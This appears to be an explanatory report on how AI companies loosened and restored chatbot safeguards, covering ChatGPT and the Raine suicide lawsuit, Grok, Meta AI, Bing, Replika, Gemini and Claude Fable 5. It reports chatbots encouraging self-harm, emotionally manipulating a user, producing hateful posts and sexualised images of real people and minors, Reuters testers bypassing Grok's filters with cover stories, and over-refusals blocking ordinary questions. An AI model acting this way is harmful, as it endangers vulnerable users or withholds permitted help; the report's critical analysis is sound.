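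Other examples show what OpenAI meant by quitting the conversation. When a user says they might kill themselves, one rejected reply changes the subject on the grounds that the model isn't comfortable with it, and another opens by saying it is not a therapist. The instruction to stay in the conversation was therefore aimed at dismissive replies, and the model still had to refuse to give methods.

### The family's argument

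Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 and amended their claim in October. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by their law firm, Edelson PC, makes the following case.

The lawyers argue that from 2022 ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm, but that OpenAI came to see these refusals as interruptions that reduced user engagement. Five days before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI replaced the refusal rule with an instruction to keep talking. The new requirements were contradictory, because the model had to continue a conversation about self-harm whatever happened while also avoiding reinforcing it. In February 2025, two months before Adam's death, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content.

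The lawyers also argue that ChatGPT followed the new rules in its chats with Adam. They describe a pattern in which it acknowledged his feelings, reassured him and kept him talking. When he said in April that he didn't want his parents to blame themselves, ChatGPT replied that he didn't owe anyone survival and offered to help him write them a letter. His use of ChatGPT rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March.

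Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, reported that the amendment changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. The family's lawyers will have to show that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. A deliberate edit to a safety rule is useful evidence of intent, if the edit did what they allege.

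### Checking the argument against the texts

The lawyers are right that OpenAI replaced a short rule about refusing with longer guidance about supporting the user, but they overstate what the old rule covered. The 2022 guidelines concern users who request content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A teenager who writes that life feels meaningless has not requested such content. The guidelines may have led the model to refuse such messages anyway, but the passage reproduced in the complaint contains no instruction to refuse "any discussion" of suicide.

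The allegation that OpenAI took self-harm off a list of disallowed content in February 2025 is weaker. It requires self-harm to have been on such a list already, but the only one in the complaint is from 2022, and the lawyers argue that OpenAI abandoned that rule in May 2024. Ostrovsky describes the February text as introducing the list of disallowed content, which fits the documents better.

The milder heading does not make the rule weaker, because the section on taking extra care also contains OpenAI's rule against helping someone build a bomb, where the approved response is a refusal. The lawyers contrast self-harm with copyright, where they say ChatGPT refuses outright. But in the February text OpenAI gave both rules "platform" status, the highest rank, which neither users nor developers can override.

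OpenAI gave the ban on enabling self-harm "platform" status, but placed the guidance on mental health conversations, including the line about never quitting, at the lower "user" level. It told the model to resolve conflicts in favour of the higher authority, so on paper the ban overrides the guidance that allegedly contradicts it. But a trained model doesn't necessarily apply a ranking strictly, and many hours of sympathetic conversation could make support harder to distinguish from encouragement. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told Ostrovsky that contradictory rules are bound to cause problems in a computer. That is a plausible prediction about the model's behaviour, even if the written rules resolve the conflict.

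The lawyers make a better point when they argue that OpenAI told the model to assume the best of users and forbade it to ask what they meant. The February text's rule on illegal behaviour does forbid the model to question a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. It is unclear whether OpenAI meant this to cover self-harm, but a model that applied it there would be unable to ask a troubled teenager about their intent.

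The quoted chats match the written rules less closely than the lawyers suggest. ChatGPT offered to help write a farewell letter and, in another reply, urged Adam to keep evidence of his plans out of his family's sight. Both replies appear to breach the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm. Under the February text, the model was also supposed to guide people towards further help. The exchanges are strong evidence that ChatGPT's protections failed, but they are at least as good evidence that the model broke OpenAI's published rules as that it followed them.

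### Did the new text change the model?

The dates in the complaint raise doubts about whether either edit changed how ChatGPT behaved. GPT-4o came out five days after the first Model Spec, so much of its training must have been finished by the time the spec was published. OpenAI called that spec a first draft and intended to use it in future training. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT was giving Adam information about suicide methods by January 2025, the month before the February text appeared.

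OpenAI says the behaviour changed much earlier. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. If that is right, the May 2024 text described what ChatGPT had already been doing for over a year. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, and it gave no test results from 2023.

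For medical advice, by comparison, the February 2025 text required models to add a short disclaimer, a recommendation to see a professional, or both. GPT-4.5, released that month, gave no disclaimers in tests by Sharma and colleagues, though it may have met the rule through referrals. Either way, nobody could have predicted from the text that the disclaimers would disappear. *SpecEval (2025)* attempts to measure how closely models follow their makers' published specifications.

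Adam's growing use of ChatGPT doesn't settle the cause either. His distress was deepening over the same months, and that alone could explain longer and darker conversations. The lawyers also blame GPT-4o's memory feature and its habit of agreeing with users, neither of which depends on the self-harm rules. (The update that made GPT-4o still more flattering, which OpenAI withdrew, came out after his death.)

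The figures are ambiguous. According to the complaint, chats rose from a few dozen a day in January to more than 300 in April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. If total messages also rose about tenfold, the share about self-harm may hardly have changed. Ostrovsky instead reports a tenfold rise in the *fraction* of conversations containing such language, which would be far more alarming. Daily counts from before and after February 12 would show whether anything changed then.

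The lawyers also cite OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, which they say shows that GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to 100% of single prompts seeking self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when OpenAI tested it in conversations with several turns. These results complicate the lawyers' own theory, because a model that had simply lost its refusals should have failed the single prompts too. The results better fit OpenAI's explanation that its safeguards work in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones.

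Edelson PC calls this explanation a distraction and argues that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. The full transcripts could confirm or refute that. Neither result would excuse OpenAI, because a company that launches a product built for long conversations should test it in long conversations.

Other safeguards failed as well. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system scored the last photograph Adam uploaded at 0% for self-harm risk, although the photograph showed preparations for his death. OpenAI's August post did not refer to him, but it acknowledged that the company's classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and said the company was adjusting the thresholds. A better classifier might have interrupted these conversations regardless of the rules in the Model Spec.

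The change of wording in May 2024 is *documented*, but its effect on Adam Raine is *alleged*. The lawyers' claim that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in users in crisis after May 2024 is also *alleged*. They make it "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but can't yet prove it. Training records could change these grades, as could a test that put the same self-harm conversations to a 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 and to GPT-4o.

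### OpenAI's answer, and the case for staying

OpenAI has said little publicly about the edits and did not respond when Ostrovsky asked for comment. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), a post by OpenAI, offers sympathy to the family and argues that the original complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively. OpenAI said it had given the court the transcripts under seal, along with "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances. The post doesn't discuss the Model Spec. On motive, OpenAI had written in August that its goal was not to hold people's attention and that it didn't measure success by time spent.

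There is a serious argument for the policy of staying in the conversation. Someone who confides that they are thinking of suicide and is told "I can't answer that" may not ask for help again. A model that keeps talking can at least repeat a crisis number, and might persuade them to call a friend. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* makes a version of this argument, describing ChatGPT as a supportive space where people can be guided to friends, family or a professional. The company worked with mental health clinicians on it.

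In an open letter of September 2025, which Edelson PC quotes, other clinicians recommended that ChatGPT answer any expression of suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, then directing them to someone they trust and to a crisis line. This is stricter than OpenAI's rule, and the February 2025 examples mark a quite similar response as a mistake. Unlike the flat refusal of 2022, though, it still directs the user to help.

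The disagreement is over whether a chatbot that keeps talking leads people to human help or replaces it. Adam's chats, as his family presents them, are a tragic example of a chatbot replacing that help. One case can't show how often each outcome happens, and OpenAI has much better data on that than anyone suing it.

### Where the lawsuit stands

No court has yet decided whether the edits were negligent or deliberate. In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among the 12. By August the cases had gone to Judge Ethan Schulman, who appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's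 *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1, 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, so the stricter standards of product liability law would not apply. If the judge agrees, the Raines would lose their claims that ChatGPT was defectively designed, though they also allege negligence.

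Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, filing separate but coordinated suits on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

### How newer models handle a crisis

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, thousands of users protested that its successors had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested that complaint and, in doing so, measured how the models respond to people in danger.

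A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios of ten fixed user messages each, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm by a minor, panic attacks and a teenager looking for an AI friend. Keeman and Keeman ran every scenario five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini (a small reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini (the smallest of the GPT-5 models they considered). An automated judge scored the resulting 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six measures.

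| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted total of all six measures | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

Empathy didn't change detectably. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but worse at staying within safe limits when a user wanted advice, and both differences were statistically significant. Despite these differences, the total barely changed.

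The averages also don't show how low the scores fell at particular points in a conversation. In the scenario with a self-harming minor, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, when the user was first opening up, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. With panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored lower for advice safety, at 7.64 against GPT-4o's 9.68.

These are three different kinds of model, so some of the gap may come from size or reasoning rather than any decision about safety. Keeman and Keeman also used the API instead of the ChatGPT app, with their own short system prompt, and their scripted user could not react to the model's replies. The crisis result does agree in direction with OpenAI's own figure of at least 25% fewer poor responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in mental health emergencies.

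The study can't show what the May 2024 edit did, because all three models came out after it. But it suggests that a model can get much better at spotting danger without returning to flat refusals.

### Looser for adults, stricter for teenagers

OpenAI has both tightened and loosened its safeguards since the Raines sued. It introduced parental controls in September 2025. The law firm Edelson PC calls them superficial because parents have to find them and switch them on. The firm cites a Washington Post reporter who got around them within minutes. It also writes that the controls don't alert parents when a child discusses suicide. This conflicts with OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which states that parents receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use.

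On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company would relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, but had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". He said that a version with more of GPT-4o's personality would follow within weeks, and that verified adults would be able to get erotica in December.

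The Raines' lawyers dispute that OpenAI ever made ChatGPT restrictive. Tests by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that something had tightened, since GPT-5 handled delusional users far better in October than in August, but they don't support the idea that the serious problems were solved. Altman gave no figures in the post, so readers could not judge how much protection OpenAI was about to give up.

Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026) summarises a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive. According to the summary, she had warned that the new "adult mode", the erotica plan, would harm users and that protections against child exploitation were too weak. Demand Progress campaigns for state AI laws, and the order of events doesn't establish that OpenAI fired her because of the warning.

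OpenAI also kept changing its written rules. The October 27, 2025 version of its *Model Spec* refers to categories of request that call for "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion is a partial or general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail. For some requests this is looser than a refusal, and for others it is stricter than what the model did before, so it is unclear without tests whether the change loosened or tightened the safeguards.

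OpenAI made the rules stricter for teenagers. In December 2025 it announced an update to the Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17, which covered self-harm and sexual role play (Gülen, 2025, *New ChatGPT rules target self-harm and sexual role play*). The company had previously described a single ideal behaviour for everyone and added protections when it knew that a user was under 18. Separate rules let it loosen ChatGPT for adults without doing the same for children, but a teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult gets the adult rules.

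Adults have also gained some protections. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let them name a trusted contact, who could be notified if the user seemed to need support. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to catch signs of risk that build up gradually. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had admitted a closely related weakness, that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

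## Which other chatbots had limits removed and then restored?

Outside OpenAI, the best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In 2025, both companies had looser limits than they later defended, and both tightened them after users or journalists exposed the results. Microsoft's Bing, the companion app Replika and Google's Gemini often appear in the same lists, but the companies behind them hurriedly added a limit and later relaxed it.

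### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok has its own app and an account on the social network X, where it replies publicly to anyone who tags it. A bad line in its system prompt can therefore affect public posts within hours.

xAI had trouble with that prompt twice before the summer of 2025. In February, users got Grok to reveal a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI deleted it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects, including one to a video of a cat drinking water. X said that someone had changed the prompt in a way that "violated xAI's internal policies and core values", according to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. Neither edit took away a safeguard in the usual sense. But after the May incident xAI started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub,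 a code-sharing site that keeps a dated record of every edit, so outsiders could read the next change for themselves.

xAI changed Grok's instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* The instruction required such claims to be well substantiated. Musk announced on July 4 that his team had "improved @Grok significantly", and xAI updated the prompt several times between Sunday and Tuesday, according to eWeek. By Tuesday, July 8, Grok was posting antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler, sometimes without provocation.

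xAI reacted the same day. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), the company credited X's users with helping it find problems quickly, and said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". It deleted the new line that night. For a while afterwards Grok replied only with pictures, as The Decoder noted, citing The Verge.

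xAI gave two explanations. Musk wrote on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A few days later the Grok team apologised and blamed a software update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update had restored old instructions, which xAI said were live for about 16 hours and included one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. xAI then removed the old code and restructured the system.

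If xAI's account is right, the published prompt never contained the main cause, so anyone watching GitHub would have seen the "politically incorrect" line but not the older instructions. Grok 4's behavior weakly supports this account. xAI released the model on July 9 with the same permission in its prompt, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* pointed out, yet there was no second outbreak on that scale in the following days. But Grok 4 was a different model, and xAI had added its hate speech filter by then.

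The loosening of the text is documented, but its effect on Grok's behaviour is inferred from timing, since nobody ran the same prompts before and after. xAI published the edit, but it did not announce the code change and explained it only after the damage was public.

The restoration did not last. xAI removed the line granting permission only from Grok 3's prompt. It later adjusted Grok 4's prompt because the model had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering, but left the line in, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. So xAI evidently did not consider the line itself a mistake.

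### Grok and pictures of real people

The second Grok case did far more harm, and it is less clear what xAI removed. The fullest public account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law. xAI told the Commissioner that it had long filtered requests and results, using classifiers that detected words such as "child", and had checked images against lists of known abuse material. Its usage policy banned sexualising children and showing real people "in a pornographic manner".

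*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cited former employees in reporting that xAI had rolled back guardrails on sexual material in 2025. The company had originally told people who reviewed Grok's outputs to skip sexual content so that the chatbot would not learn to make it, but it had changed that rule by the summer. From the spring onwards, one person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

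xAI was also making the tool more powerful and easier to reach. In March 2025 it let people generate images by tagging Grok's account on X, and about a month later it let them edit images the same way. In July it introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable after an edit. The new generator also had a "spicy mode" for adult content. Then, on December 23 and 24, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the platform, including pictures that other people had posted.

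Within days, users were asking Grok to put real women and children in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok's account was posting the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that it published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated a total of about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Both estimates are extrapolations, and the Commissioner took no position on the exact volume.

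In its first official response, on January 3, X blamed the people writing the prompts and threatened to suspend them, but announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. The companies later told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had bypassed the safeguards with innocent-sounding words.

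That explanation accounts for at most part of the problem. If the employee's 90% estimate is even roughly right, Grok had been granting such requests for months before anyone needed a trick. X also had public notice, since a June 2025 post about Grok editing photos of women this way drew more than 27 million views, according to Siddiqui and colleagues.

The edit button gave millions of people quick access to a tool whose safeguards were already weak, but it did not itself remove a safeguard. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built", and there is some evidence for both. *Reported* evidence indicates that the reviewers' rules were loosened. By contrast, xAI never made a separate privacy assessment for Grok's account on X, arguing that the account was only another way to reach existing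 features. The Commissioner disagreed, because pictures made through the account appeared in public threads by default.

### The limits of January 2026

xAI says it began investigating on December 28. It brought in its first technical limits on January 8, eleven days later. From then on, only paying subscribers could make images through Grok's account on X, and xAI says it also stopped the account from answering requests for sexualised pictures of identifiable people. TechSpot found large gaps in the first of these limits. Free users could still edit images on X's desktop site, by long-pressing a picture in the X app, or in Grok's own app.

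On January 14, X's safety team announced further limits, saying that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing for either paying or free users. X would also block everyone from generating such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the statement quoted by DW. Musk invited users to try to break the moderation.

The next afternoon, reporters still had little trouble altering pictures. The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could do so with the edit button, and staff at The Verge could still make "nudified" images.

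Nine Reuters reporters ran a more systematic check, published on February 3 as Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to make them sexually provocative or humiliating. They invented cover stories in which the person in the photo had not consented, and sometimes added that the person was shy or had survived abuse. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

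| Reuters test | Requests | Grok complied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases where Grok complied, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. When Grok did not comply, the reason was often unclear. Grok sometimes returned an error message or a picture of somebody else, and it described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time.

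The fall from 82% to 67% may mean that xAI improved something between the two rounds, but with so few requests it could also be chance. Reuters had no results from before January 14, so its test can't show how much difference the limits made. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, on which Grok may have been stricter.

Other figures suggest that the limits did reduce the number of sexualized images Grok posted publicly. AI Forensics, a European research group, sampled Grok's images and found people in minimal clothing in over half of those from the last week of December, but in only about 10% of those from January 13 and 14. Reuters also found that Grok's public account had stopped producing such images in bulk. Yet Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in most of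 the user-generated Grok content it examined in mid-January. These results don't necessarily conflict. People can use Grok through its account on X, a private chat inside X, or its own app and website, and xAI seems to have curbed these images in the most visible of the three first.

X could keep the promise in its January 14 statement while Grok still made some of these pictures, for instance in private chats in countries where they were legal. But xAI made a broader claim to the Canadian Commissioner, writing that on January 14 it had extended the block on sexualised images of identifiable people to all three entry points and all users. The Reuters results are very hard to reconcile with that claim.

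### Did Grok's restrictions hold?

An Amsterdam court examined the question in March in a case brought by Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online abuse. xAI's lawyers said stringent safeguards had been in place since January 20, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*. The second Reuters round, a week after that date, still succeeded two times in three. The court was not persuaded that xAI had made such images impossible. On March 26 it banned xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people in the Netherlands without their explicit permission, one of the first rulings of its kind, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). The penalty for ignoring the order is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

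In March, X told the Canadian Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner replied that the reduction meant little without the starting total, and that xAI had given no figures for Grok's own app and website.

By June, xAI had told the Commissioner that it had also improved its detection of requests to remove clothing and of images showing minors, and had barred free users from Grok's main image-making tab. The Commissioner accepted that the companies now had layers of safeguards, but concluded on June 11 that they had not shown the safeguards to be effective. He had asked them to suspend the image tool until they could. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that they declined and that he had no power to compel them. xAI and X did agree to a yearly audit by an independent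 third party, with statistics on how well the safeguards work. If those figures become public, they would be the first good evidence on whether the restored limits held.

The next day, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. This is weaker evidence about the generator than the Reuters test, because a platform can still host old images after its generator stops making new ones.

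The dispute over who is responsible continued through the rest of 2026. xAI has maintained that users are primarily responsible for what they create, and in July it sued a man who had used Grok to sexualise images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). That same month, Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sought a court order requiring xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Asato alleges that Grok generated sexualised images of her without her consent.

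Regulators have been slower. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12. In October, after X fixed a separate weakness in how it keeps pornography from children, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The case was still open, with no findings against X. The European Commission announced its own investigation on January 26 and had not finished it when Vergnolle wrote about it on December 3, a day after an EU ban on AI "nudification" took effect. Vergnolle notes that none of X's three yearly risk reports to the Commission assessed Grok.

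xAI only partly restored Grok's limits. Grok's public account became much more restrained within about three weeks of the edit button's launch. The rest of the product was still failing simple tests at the end of January, and xAI had not demonstrated a fix by June. The most detailed test is now ten months old, so it can't show how Grok behaves today.

### Meta AI and romantic role-play

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had pushed staff to loosen limits on its chatbots to make them more engaging. According to the Journal's sources, Meta made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. In the newspaper's tests, the chatbots took part in sexual role-play even with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests contrived and denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards, but it stopped accounts registered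 to minors from using its main assistant for sexual role-play.

Four months later, Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* quotes a passage under which it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. Whatever Meta changed in April, it left in place a written rule that allowed a milder version of the same behaviour.

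Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages allowing chatbots to flirt or engage in romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent questions earlier that month, according to the Reuters story published by Global News. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that such content was inconsistent with the company's policies and "never should have been allowed", and admitted that enforcement had been unreliable. But a passage in an approved rulebook is hard to describe as a failure of enforcement, because people who followed the rulebook would have allowed these conversations.

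Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, complained in a letter to Zuckerberg that Meta had "made retractions only after this alarming content came to light" (Hawley, 2025, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). Meta's own account of the timing supports this. Hawley also demanded that the company preserve its records, which might show when Meta added the passage to its rules and whether it replaced a stricter one.

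For now, it is *documented* only that Meta's rules allowed romantic conversations with children and that Meta deleted that permission in August 2025. The claim that Meta had earlier loosened a tighter limit is *reported*. According to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*, Meta did not publish a new version of the standards, so nobody outside the company can check the corrected wording.

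At the end of August, Meta added limits beyond those it had restored. It said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them, and it limited which AI characters they could use. On self-harm, this is close to the flat refusal that OpenAI gave up in 2024, although Meta said its chatbots would direct teenagers to expert help. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls, but they could still use the general assistant.

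Like OpenAI's rules for teenagers, these limits work better when the company knows a user's age. The April tests used accounts registered to minors, where the limits are easy to apply.

### Bing, Replika and Gemini: limits added, then relaxed

Microsoft opened a chatbot version of its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023, with no strict cap on conversation length. Users soon posted long exchanges in which the chatbot became hostile or emotional. In the best-known exchange, published on February 16, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

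The next day, Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day (a turn is one question and its answer). It said very long conversations could confuse the underlying model. Many users disliked the cap, and on February 21 Microsoft raised it to 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day. By June the limits were 30 and 300.

Microsoft announced both the tightening and the later loosenings, with a number and a date for each, which is a much better record than most later cases offer. A cap on conversation length is a crude safeguard, since it cut off harmless conversations as readily as strange ones, and Microsoft could reasonably relax it as the model improved. But Microsoft did not publish tests showing how often long conversations went wrong at each new setting, so outsiders had to take the improvement on trust. The weakness in long conversations was real and lasting, and OpenAI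 acknowledged a similar one in ChatGPT in August 2025.

Luka, which makes the AI companion Replika, for a time sold erotic role-play to paying subscribers. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and the lack of real age checks. Around the same time, users in many countries found that their companions had begun to deflect sexual messages, a change Luka had made without notice.

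Many subscribers were distressed, and some said it was as if a partner's personality had changed overnight. In late March, Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that the company would loosen the limit for people who had joined before February 1 by letting them switch back to the earlier version. The limit stayed in place for newer users.

In February 2024, Google let its chatbot, then being renamed Gemini, generate pictures of people. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of ethnicities, partly as a safeguard against the stereotypes of earlier image generators. Users found that it did so even when the result was historically absurd, such as Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. It also refused some ordinary requests, such as pictures of white people.

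On February 22 Google paused the generation of all pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, explained the next day that the tuning had failed to account for cases that should not show a range of people, and that the model had become far more cautious than intended. A colleague expected the feature back within weeks, but Google did not restore it until the end of August, with a new image model and at first only for paying users writing in English. The new version still refused to make realistic pictures of identifiable people or of minors. Google did not return to the February settings when it lifted the pause, so it makes little sense to count the feature's return as the removal of a safeguard.

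### How long each change lasted, and what ended it

| Case | First change | How long it lasted | What ended it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's "politically incorrect" line, 2025 | Loosened | About two days | Users' posts and press coverage | The line was in Grok 4's prompt within days |
| Grok's edits of real people, 2025–26 | Loosened, and a new feature added | 15 to 22 days from the edit button to the main limits, or most of a year from the first reported signs | Public outcry, press and regulators | Failed tests in January, no demonstrated fix by June |
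| Meta's rule on romantic talk with children | Loosened, according to press reports | Start unknown, ended August 2025 | Questions from Reuters | Stricter limits for teenagers |
| Bing's cap on turns, 2023 | Tightened | Four days at its strictest | Users' complaints | Microsoft kept raising the cap |
| Replika's ban on erotic role-play, 2023 | Tightened | About seven weeks | Users' complaints | Lifted only for older accounts |
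| Gemini's pause on pictures of people, 2024 | Tightened | About six months | A new model from Google | Returned with narrower limits |

In all three cases where limits were loosened, the company's own checks failed to end the problem before outsiders exposed it. This list can't show how often internal checks succeed, because a weakened filter that a company quietly repairs on the first day doesn't make the news. At xAI, the checks failed despite warnings from staff. Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety teams at X repeatedly told management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images.

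Visibility seems to explain much of the difference in how quickly companies acted. Grok posted its praise of Hitler in public, and xAI acted within a day. Meta's chatbots talked with teenagers in private, and the rule that permitted it became public only because someone gave Reuters the document containing it. Grok's image edits fit the same pattern, since xAI restricted the public account first, while the private chats and the separate app kept complying with requests.

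Regulators did not end any of these episodes alone, although Ofcom opened its investigation two days before X announced its main limits, and the threat may have helped. Regulators have mattered more since the limits were announced. Reporters could show that Grok still failed, but xAI answered Reuters' questions only with "Legacy Media Lies". The Canadian Commissioner obtained dates, internal risk assessments and a promise of audits, and the Amsterdam court could impose a daily fine.

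Limits are also harder to restore in some parts of a product than in others. xAI could delete a sentence from a prompt in one evening and put it back just as easily. To fix the image problem, it had to block the same requests at three entry points, in a system that, by several accounts, its own staff had been training on sexual material for months.

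## What did Anthropic disclose when it loosened Claude Fable 5's filters?

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had loosened the biology filter on Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. Few companies have documented a loosened safeguard as fully. Anthropic explained why and how it made the change and reported the size of the effect, but did not disclose how many dangerous requests the new filter lets through. Two months earlier, it had launched the same model with a safeguard that worked without notifying users, then abandoned that design within two days.

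### Visible filters at launch

Fable 5 came out on June 9. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept for a small number of trusted partners, and differs only in its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Anthropic's apps sent requests that set off one of these classifiers to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notified the user. The API blocked such requests and returned a reason, unless the developer had set up a fallback.

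Anthropic later wrote that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so that people could use the model for other things while the company refined the filter. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions.

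Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the day after launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic said that week that it was tuning the biology and cybersecurity classifiers to fire less often, but it didn't tie any adjustment to a version or date. One question asked twice is weak evidence that the filter changed. If Anthropic did adjust it in between, the company silently loosened a safeguard, though the change was about as harmless as such a change could be.

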